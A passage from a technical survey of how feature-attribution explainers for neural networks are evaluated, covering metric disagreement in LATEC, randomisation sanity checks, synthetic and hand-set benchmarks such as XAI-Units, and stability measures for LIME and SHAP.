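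For each image explainer, dataset and network, they tested whether the metrics of one kind gave the explainer ranks that were closer together than random ranks. They used a Levene test, which compares variances, at the 10% level, so random ranks would pass about one time in ten.

| Kind of metric | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 44% |
| Stability | 40% |
| Conciseness | 100% |
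| Average, weighted by number of metrics | 51% |

The overall figure of about half is inflated by the three conciseness metrics, which always agreed. Klein and colleagues doubt those metrics, which treat every pixel separately and so rate a compact blob as more complex than a few scattered dots. The averages also leave out three explainers that use transformers' attention weights, for which the faithfulness metrics passed only 17% of the time.

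Agreement depended heavily on the explainer. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), about 27% of tests passed. On the faithfulness metrics alone, the tests for occlusion never passed and those for Expected Gradients (another name for Gradient Shap) always did. A test on six or 11 metrics can easily miss moderate agreement, so a failed test does not show that the ranks were random. Still, two researchers who each pick a different one or two of these metrics have a good chance of getting different rankings.

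### Why the metrics in LATEC disagree

The table shows how some of the metrics ranked seven of the 17 explainers on images. LRP attention is one of the three methods for transformers.

| Explainer | Deletion | Region perturbation | ROAD | Average over 11 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
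| LRP attention | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 10 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 3 | 8 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 17 | 16 | 10 | 14.7 |

Klein and colleagues found that a metric tends to rank an explainer highly when the two work in similar ways. For example, region perturbation replaces whole patches of an image, much as occlusion does, and ranks occlusion third. Deletion, which replaces pixels in much smaller steps, ranks it fifteenth. A study that tested occlusion with region perturbation alone would make occlusion look excellent, perhaps unintentionally.

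Metrics that are calculated in similar ways also agree with each other. Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion gave similar rankings, but this is weak evidence that the rankings are correct, because all three metrics can produce off-distribution inputs and so may share the same error. ROAD, which was designed to avoid that error, correlated negatively with them. The correlation between ROAD and deletion, calculated from the ranks in the image results, is −0.18.

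The blurriness objection fits these results well. Six of the 17 explainers (Grad-CAM, its two relatives and the three attention methods) produce coarse maps from deep network layers. ROAD ranks these six in the top six places, while deletion ranks them between sixth and fourteenth. ROAD may rank them highest because they are the most faithful, but it would also do so if it scored smooth maps higher regardless of faithfulness.

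### LATEC's ranking and its weaknesses

The team proposes ranking the explainers separately under each of many metrics, then reporting the mean, median and standard deviation of each explainer's ranks. A large standard deviation indicates that the metrics conflict, which an average of raw scores would hide. Using ranks also prevents one metric with extreme scores from dominating the average.

Based on the resulting ranks, Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, saying it is consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. None of the 18 earlier studies had tested it. The recommendation holds for flat images and scans. On point clouds, however, Expected Gradients tied for eighth place among 14 explainers on faithfulness. Its average rank was 8.0, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from random ranking. It was also eighth for stability.

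On scans, three of the faithfulness metrics produced exactly the same ranking of all 17 explainers, although one was designed to correct the other two and ranked the explainers differently from them on images. The shared ranking also largely follows the order in which the paper lists the explainers, with 12 of the 17 in sequence. Software often keeps items in their listed order when scores are tied or missing, so these three rankings may contain no information. Without them, DeepLIFT would move from fifth place to first for faithfulness on scans.

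LIME and KernelSHAP may have performed poorly on images because of their settings. The team divided each image into roughly 200 patches but ran both methods with only ten altered copies of each input, and ten outputs are too few to determine a coefficient for every patch. The team's advice against using these methods on complex data may therefore reflect the small number of samples.

When the scores were too similar to tell the explainers apart, the team adjusted the settings of some metrics before ranking. It also discarded all negative attributions so that it could run the same tests on every explainer. Neither step is unreasonable, but both can change the ranks.

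LATEC also has no random control, so it can only show that one explainer did better than another. It could not have detected ROAR's most important finding, that several popular explainers did worse than chance. And if the metrics measure different things, an explainer's average rank depends on how many metrics of each kind the team happened to include.

### Do averaged gradients help?

Klein and colleagues (LATEC) report that, contrary to Hooker and colleagues (ROAR), they found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad. The two studies clearly conflict only over VarGrad, because ROAR also found no benefit from ordinary SmoothGrad and LATEC did not test SmoothGrad-Squared.

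Hooker and colleagues applied VarGrad to the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, then retrained the network and compared accuracy. Klein and colleagues did not retrain, and they applied VarGrad to their five best explainers, which included Integrated Gradients but not the other two. Finding out whether the metric or the explainer caused the different outcome would require scoring the same VarGrad maps with both ROAR and the LATEC metrics.

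### Testing the metrics themselves

LATEC is partly a meta-evaluation, a test of metrics rather than explainers. Earlier, in 2020, Tomsett and others applied reliability tests from psychometrics to metrics for heatmaps. In psychometrics, these tests check whether questions about the same trait rank people in the same way. Rong and colleagues describe the agreement they found as alarmingly low. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) say the result shows that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

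Metrics can also be tested without comparing them to one another. A 2022 study by Chan and others counted how often each metric scored a faithful explanation above a random one. MetaQuantus, a 2023 framework from the group behind Quantus, checks whether a metric's results stay steady after small changes and shift after disruptive ones.

These tests can expose a bad metric, but passing them does not show that a metric measures faithfulness. A metric that consistently gave smooth heatmaps high scores could be steady under small changes and also score most real explanations above random noise. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that even a perfectly reliable metric may measure the wrong thing for a given use, so someone first has to justify what it measures.

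### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open and that each metric fills them in differently. They write a metric as a combination of three parts:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, the altered inputs to run the model on. The rule $\ell$ scores how strongly the model's response to each one supports the explanation $e$, and the rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines these scores into a single number. The team rewrites eight published metrics in this form without changing how each ranks explanations. The table shows five of them.

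| Metric | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | selected features missing | large drop in score | one comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | top $k$ features altered, for several $k$ | large drop in score | average |
| Sufficiency | only selected features left | small drop in score | one comparison |
| Infidelity | random changes | drop close to the predicted one | average |
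| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features missing | drops that track the attributions | correlation |

The first two metrics differ only in their comparisons. The third reverses both the comparison and the response of the first. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

The open choices can be enough to make a different attribution score best on each metric. In the team's own example, a model has four on/off features and scores 20 with all four on. Switching off each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses only these single changes, and the other two metrics use the top two features of each attribution.

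| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of each single-feature change but ranks last on the other two metrics. Its top two features alone produce a score of only 1. The model is ordinary, since switching a feature on never lowers the score.

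### Different questions or bad instruments?

Shanklin and colleagues consider two other possible reasons for such conflicts. Researchers might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, or the metrics might be imperfect measures of a single quantity, which is close to the measurement view. They reject the second reason for the metrics they study because each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does, so the metrics differ in what they define and not in how accurately they compute it.

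This argument is weaker than it looks, because even a badly designed formula defines some quantity exactly. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed gives higher scores to explanations that select features that do not matter, yet it meets all the team's conditions for a metric. A metric can therefore fit the three-part form without measuring faithfulness.

Comparing ROAD with deletion is a better test. Both remove the pixels with the highest attributions and check whether the model does worse, but they fill the gaps differently. Someone who wants to know which pixels mattered rarely cares how the network reacts to black squares, so the two should roughly agree if both work. In LATEC, their rankings had a slightly negative correlation. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of fill could be part of either the question or the measuring procedure. The second seems more plausible here,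 especially since ROAD's less conspicuous fill made the two removal orders agree better.

The specification view is stronger for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The two metrics conflict on $0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2x_3$, a function with no training data and so no unfamiliar inputs, and better technique would not reconcile them. A user has to decide whether to ask which features were sufficient for the output or which were necessary.

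### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders face such a decision when they turn down an application, because the law requires them to state the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and others at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons.

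The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's among the factors, and names those with the largest shares in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest value of a faithfulness metric. The metric replaces the values of random groups of factors with the reference applicant's, using KernelSHAP's weights. It then correlates the drop in the score with the fraction of the notice's factors that were in the group.

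Writing the procedure this way reveals two choices that need justification, one of which is the reference applicant. Nair and others allow several, but their illustration uses someone at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application and help the applicant qualify, and one of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those who only just passed.

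The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice that gives two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. The last two columns show the removal metrics for the same example.

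| Notice | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, enquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments, high credit use | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The first notice is best by Shapley values and sufficiency, and the second is best by comprehensiveness. If the figure for credit use were wrong, an applicant who received the first notice would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in that notice.

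Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can mislead when factors interact. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes support a reference near the approval threshold but do not settle how a notice should treat interactions.

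## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Disputes over faithfulness metrics are hard to settle because nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary model. Some researchers have therefore built tests in which they know the right explanation, or at least know that it has to change when the model does. The simplest test replaces a trained network's weights with random values and checks whether the explanation changes.

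### Replacing trained weights with random ones

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without any network, and its output can look much like a heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

The model randomisation test compares explanations of a network before and after random numbers replace its trained weights. The cascading version randomises the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the rest. The explanation should change, since the weights hold everything the network has learned.

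The data randomisation test trains a second network with the same design on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot be showing how images relate to labels.

Adebayo and colleagues used an ImageNet network, which they randomised in 17 blocks, and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured the similarity of heatmaps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by two measures from image processing. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches.

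"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM heatmaps together, failed the model test because their heatmaps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was randomized.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation of signed attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the correlation of their absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the heatmap.

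This happens because both explainers multiply by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 5, and the trained network's gradient is 1 everywhere, so gradient times input is (0, 0, 1, 5). If the random network's gradient is 2 or −2 on the third pixel and 1 or −1 on the fourth, its gradient times input is (0, 0, ±2, ±5). The rank correlation between the two networks' explanations is always 1 when computed on absolute values, but with signs kept it averages 0 over the four sign combinations.

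Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. Later summaries of the original experiments still disagree on which methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing, while Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing both tests. They warn that outcomes depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset. Their table has no result for LIME or KernelSHAP.

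Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the similarity measure. On SSIM, its heatmaps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar as those of the two explainers that failed, so a team using only SSIM would probably have failed all three.

### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good explainer fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and similar heatmaps would then be correct for both. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, because they often show one centred object.

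They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to treat the image differently from a random one, and tried the plain gradient and Guided Backprop on them:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. Its Guided Backprop heatmaps looked clearly different from a random network's.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Both explainers highlighted the object that mattered to each network.
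- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. For a network with 77% accuracy, both explainers highlighted the relevant picture. For a random network they highlighted both pictures.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model. They are weaker support for using it, because Yona and Greenfeld show example heatmaps without similarity scores, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging heatmaps by eye. An explanation method whose output depends on the model in specially designed tasks may also miss most of what an ordinary classifier has learned.

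### Why noise passes and good explanations can fail

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with a removal test on three ImageNet networks and 1,000 images. The removal test replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones. Guided Backprop did badly on the randomisation test, but on the removal test it and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

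They give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that the similarity measures reward noise. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two heatmaps, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average brightness by

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor tiny. Correlation has the same flaw. Suppose an explainer runs an edge detector and adds fresh noise with three times the standard deviation of the edges. Two of its heatmaps have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so it would appear to respond to the network although it never uses it. Gradients of deep networks are themselves noisy, which may partly explain their good scores.

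The second reason is that a correct explanation should partly survive randomisation. If a pixel has no effect on the output of a network's lower layers, no change to the upper layers can make it affect the prediction. Skip connections also carry information past a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP heatmaps barely changed.

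Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one is ten times as large as those in the other. If random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the paper's formula implies that the weaker group's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time.

Five of the six researchers also co-wrote the paper that introduced LRP, which does well on the test they trust more. They accept that removal tests are imperfect too. But their argument about noise doesn't depend on which test is better, and it is a strong reason not to rank explainers by how much their heatmaps change. They recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect.

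The order of randomisation also matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied three versions of the test to one explainer. For the fourth layer, the correlation with the original heatmap was 0.02 when the test shuffled layers from the top down, −0.18 when it shuffled them from the bottom up and 0.92 when it shuffled only that layer.

### Two repairs

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström and colleagues (2023) proposed two changes to the test and reported that these changes made it more reliable. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents the same two tests.

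The smooth version averages the explanations of many slightly altered copies of the input before comparing heatmaps. Averaging over 100 copies cuts the noise in the edge-detector example by a factor of ten and raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.92, which makes it clear that the explainer ignores the network.

The efficient version does not compare heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes when the whole network is random, using the entropy $\xi$ of its values. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, gives the score as

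$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}$$

For example, suppose that six of a heatmap's eight pixels share one value and the other two share another, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the random network's heatmap has four equally common values, its entropy is 2 bits and the score is 1.47. An edge detector scores zero, and so does an explainer that returns equally complex noise for both networks.

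This fix assumes that a random network should have a more complicated explanation. That seems reasonable on average, but a random network might happen to depend mainly on one corner of the image. A correct heatmap would then be simple, and the explainer would get a lower score for producing it.

A clear failure on a randomisation test is informative if the network's output changed but the explanation, including its signs, did not. Such an explanation cannot be used to find out what the network learned in training. A pass rules out very little, since noise can also pass. The dispute supports the measurement view, because whether a method passed or failed often depended on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would be read as encouragement for stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

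### Data generated from a formula

Randomisation tests can only show that an explanation should change, not what it should be. A researcher who generates the data can specify how much each feature contributes to the outcome. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used the formula

$$Y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon$$

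where $g$ sets the shape of the effect, $\beta_j$ its strength, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The true effect of feature $j$ in a given row is $\beta_j g(x_j)$. They trained 200 networks for each setting with 12 features, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test rows.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did well when the baseline was the average of each feature. Methods that average over many baselines, such as DeepSHAP, also did well. Gradient times input worked for linear effects but was much less accurate for non-linear ones. LRP's α-β rule also did badly on non-linear effects. The correlations for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero, and some were strongly negative for binary features.

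The gradient scores poorly largely because the test measures correlation. If a feature's effect is $\beta x$, the correct gradient is $\beta$ in every row. A constant does not correlate with anything, so the score reflects only small irregularities in the trained network.

A second simulation tested whether explainers could identify which features matter at all. Only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and each explainer had to rank those 10 highest. The plain gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an average baseline were much weaker, because even an important feature gets an attribution near zero when its value is average. DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule was among the most reliable. The plain gradient thus went from one of the worst explainers to one of the best when the question changed, as the specification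 view predicts.

Koenen and Wright also repeated Krishna and colleagues' COMPAS comparison and again found that explainers ranked features differently. But when they compared attributions for one feature across all defendants, most explainers other than plain gradients gave highly correlated results. They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

A feature with effects of 1, 2 and 3 on three people shows how this can happen. Its attributions are 1, 2 and 3 with a zero baseline, and −1, 0 and 1 with an average baseline. Both sets correlate perfectly with the true effects, but the second person's attribution falls from 2 to 0, which could move the feature from the top of that person's feature ranking to the bottom. The study is good evidence for this explanation in simple cases, but its simulated data had no correlated features and no interactions.

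### Correlated features and XAI-Bench

XAI-Bench, a suite released in 2021, draws tabular features from known statistical distributions and can vary how strongly they are correlated. Koenen and Wright note that it uses Shapley values as the right explanation. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used it to compare five explainers and found that correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of explainer did. More features also made explanations worse, especially LIME's. Exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features, and the comparison needed several random seeds to be reliable.

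When correlation was high, MAPLE did better than methods based on Shapley values. MAPLE fits a linear model to nearby data and uses a forest of decision trees to determine which rows count as near.

Shapley methods can score poorly even when the benchmark's correct answers are Shapley values, because there is more than one kind of Shapley value. Suppose a model computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. At the input (1, 1), the usual version of SHAP returns (1, 0). The conditional version returns (0.55, 0.45) for normally distributed features, because knowing $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$. A benchmark that uses the conditional values as the correct answer would give (1, 0) a large error, although (1, 0) describes the model exactly. Correlation between features can therefore lower an explainer's score without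 making its explanation of the model less accurate.

### Is the model or the explainer to blame?

A more basic problem with tests on generated data is that the formula behind the labels describes the data, while an explainer describes the trained model, which may not have learned the formula. Suppose the label depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$ in 95% of rows. A network that uses only $x_2$ is still about 95% accurate. The test treats $x_1$ as the right answer, so an explainer that correctly names $x_2$ scores zero.

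Graph benchmarks with planted patterns have the same problem. Suppose a researcher takes a graph with no closed loops and attaches five nodes in the shape of a house, a square with a triangular roof. A network can recognise the house by its roof alone. If it does, an explainer that returns the three roof nodes is right about the network but recovers only three of the five planted nodes.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object that the known answers in OpenXAI's synthetic data may not match what an imperfectly trained model has learned. Koenen and Wright partly allow for this by expecting even a good explainer to do worse on weak effects, which are harder for a network to learn.

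A low score on such a test is therefore ambiguous until someone checks whether the model uses the planted feature. One way to check is to change only that feature and see whether the output changes. If it does not, the model is not using the feature, and the explainer should not be marked down for leaving it out.

A high score is usually more informative than a low one, because the network has to learn the planted feature and the explainer has to find it. But an explainer that highlighted closed loops would find every planted house without using the network. Running it on a randomised network as well would expose this.

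### Networks with weights set by hand

In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing synthetic datasets with small networks, choosing each network's weights to produce one particular behaviour. This lets them test one behaviour at a time, as programmers test individual functions of a program. They calculate the right attribution by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

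Every explainer was nearly perfect on a plain weighted sum, for both the hand-set and the trained networks. The table gives the mean squared error on four harder behaviours, first for the hand-set network and then for the trained one. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders.

| Explainer | One feature cancels another | One feature sets another's weight | A value of zero matters | Logical OR |
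|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 → 0.060 | 0.000 → 0.084 | 0.000 → 0.345 | 0.000 → 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 → 0.108 | 0.000 → 0.124 | 11.899 → 0.953 | 3.287 → 0.066 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 → 0.068 | 0.073 → 0.074 | 0.000 → 0.218 | 0.010 → 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 → 0.574 | 0.128 → 0.131 | 0.000 → 0.301 | 0.352 → 0.180 |
| LIME with linear regression | 0.179 → 0.253 | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.000 → 0.247 | 0.064 → 0.063 |

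Some of these failures have simple causes. Gradient times input gives no credit to a feature whose value is zero, even when the zero is informative, as with a heart rate of zero. Gradients can also miss features that cancel each other out, because the cancellation can switch off a unit in the network. For example, if a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 10c)$, then at $x_1 = 3$ and $c = 1$ the output and all the gradients are zero. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients returns (0, 0), which hides the fact that $c$ cancels the effect of $x_1$, while the Shapley values are (1.5, −1.5).

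KernelSHAP's errors are more surprising because, with the same baseline and enough samples, it should return the same values as Shapley sampling. Its error on logical OR was 35 times as large. Too few samples seem a more likely cause than its use of a linear model, to which Lee and colleagues attribute its poor results. If so, KernelSHAP can do better than the table shows.

The third column shows the ambiguity of tests on trained networks, where an error may come from the explainer or the network. Four explainers made no error on the hand-set network but had errors of 0.218 to 0.345 on the trained one. The trained network's predictions had a mean squared error of 1.1, so much of the explainers' apparent error probably comes from the network.

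Hand-set networks can also make an explainer look worse than it does on trained networks. Gradient times input had an error of 3.287 on the hand-set OR network and only 0.066 on the trained one. On features that cancel each other out, Integrated Gradients did much worse than Shapley sampling for the hand-set network but slightly better for the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. A failure on a hand-set network therefore shows that the explainer can fail on that behaviour, but not that it usually does.

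### A fault in Captum

In one hand-set network, some features add the same amount to the logit of every class, so they don't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Testing explainers on this network revealed a fault in the widely used Captum library, whose version of DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 while every other explainer had an error of zero.

Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step. The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logits and then normalising the attributions across classes. Captum normalised when the user explained probabilities but not when the user explained logits. When logits were explained, the error was 0.991 without normalisation and zero with it.

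On trained networks, Captum's default had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-set models would not have revealed the fault. This is good evidence for the implementation view, and it shows that tests on hand-set networks can be useful in practice even if those networks are unlike real ones.

### Images and language models

XAI-Units also includes tasks for which nobody can set the weights by hand, so a poor score could again be due to either the network or the explainer. In one task, networks classify shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape was equally common on every background, three explainers placed about 95% of their attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer focused less on the shape, but the scores would look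 the same if the explainers worked less well on transformers.

For text, the team trained two versions of a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. Feature ablation, which removes one word or part of a word at a time, scored 0.078 on the first version and 1.000 on the second, where 1 means it attributed the response entirely to the trigger. The second model responded to the trigger more reliably, which probably explains the difference. Integrated Gradients scored close to zero on both, perhaps because it relies on points partway between two words, which have no clear meaning.

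### Additive models

It is also possible to train a model on real data and still know the right answer, provided the model is a sum of separate parts. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

where each part $f_j$ uses only the features in the set $D_j$. The value of each part is its true contribution, whatever the model has learned, so an error cannot be the fault of training.

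When an additive term of a model uses two features, how to split its value between them is disputed. The MatchEffects algorithm avoids this by comparing only the total for each term. If the model is $x_1 + x_2x_3$ and the input is (1, 2, 3), the terms equal 1 and 6. An explainer that returns (1, 3, 3) or (1, 6, 0) passes, because in both cases the last two attributions sum to 6. But if the terms share features, as in $x_1 + x_1x_2$, the algorithm has to merge them all, and the comparison is little more than a completeness check.

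Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas and trained models on real data. The table shows some of the errors on real data, measured as the cosine distance between the true contributions and the explainer's. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The smooth models fit a curve or surface for each part.

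| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, smooth model | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| HELOC, smooth model | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| HELOC, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

SHAP's success follows largely from the mathematics. When a model is a sum of separate parts, the usual Shapley values give each part's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, which gives exactly the true contribution. They multiply the slopes that LIME returns by the feature values, so LIME can describe the curve correctly and still score badly. If a part is $x^2$ and $x = 3$, the slope nearby is about 6 and the product is 18, although the part contributes 9.

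This also explains why MAPLE can do much worse than SHAP here but beat Shapley methods on XAI-Bench. Carmichael and Scheirer's right answer ignores correlation between features, and a different explainer can do better when the right answer is defined differently. Even when the model's workings are known, someone still has to choose what the explanation should report.

On the generated formulas, every explainer got worse as the number of features and interactions grew, though SHAP remained the best. LIME failed to return any explanation for many of the harder formulas, which is the only reason it seemed to improve with more features. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that explainers that do poorly on additive models should not be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more interactions, and they recommend interpretable models instead.

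SHAP recovered the contributions inside several trained models almost exactly, so these results do not support the strongest form of the rejection view. However, those contributions could be read directly from the models, so SHAP was not needed in the cases where it has been shown to work.

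## Whether explanations are stable and what instability shows

Stability tests don't require a known correct explanation. They measure how much an explanation changes when someone repeats the run on the same input and model, when the input changes slightly, or when an equally accurate model replaces the first one. An explainer can pass one test and fail another. For example, the plain gradient involves no random sampling, so it never changes between runs, but it can change sharply between neighbouring inputs.

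Terminology varies between papers. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) calls variation between runs "inconsistency" and variation between similar inputs "instability", while other papers use "stability" or "robustness" for either. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations* (2024) also counts sensitivity to the explainer's settings.

### Repeated runs

The random sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP matters most when it changes the order of the features. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much of a ranking survives repetition. They run an explainer 50 times on one input and fit a smooth density curve to the 50 attributions of each feature. The separation between two features with curves $p$ and $q$ is

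$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

The separation is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if its top $k$ features are separated by at least a threshold, which the team sets to 0.9.

Suppose two features have average attributions of 0.30 and 0.20, and both are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their separation is 0.81, below the 0.9 needed for their order to count as reliable. Quadrupling the number of samples would typically halve the standard deviation and raise the separation to 0.98. A separation of 0.9 requires the averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart, and a single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

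Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE and a control that assigns random scores on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. The table gives the results for a random forest. Ties count for both sides, so the percentages for opposite comparisons can add up to more than 100%.

| Comparison | Churn | Diabetes | Heart Disease | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP at least as stable as LIME | 100% | 100% | 74% | 96% |
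| LIME at least as stable as SHAP | 0% | 0% | 36% | 16% |
| Random at least as stable as LIME | 18% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Random at least as stable as DiCE | 96% | 34% | 64% | 82% |

SHAP was also more stable than LIME for three other kinds of model. On Churn and Diabetes, its attributions were practically identical in every run, which the team explains by the large number of samples. LIME and SHAP had the same sample setting, so the comparison is fair at that setting, but a user could make LIME more stable by sampling more.

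Groups of features can be more reliable than their exact order. On Churn, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were separated for only about 30%.

A good explainer can have a low $k$. If two features matter almost equally to the model, a good explainer will often swap them, and in tests on synthetic data $k$ fell as the true importances moved closer together. The measure can also separate features that it should not. Two features with the same average attribution have no meaningful order, but if one varies 20 times as much as the other, their separation is 0.94 and the measure treats them as separated. Conti and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Anyone re-implementing the measure also has to choose which pairs to compare, because the formal definition uses every pair among the top $k$ features, while the explanation beneath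 it mentions only neighbours in the ranking.

### Small changes to the input

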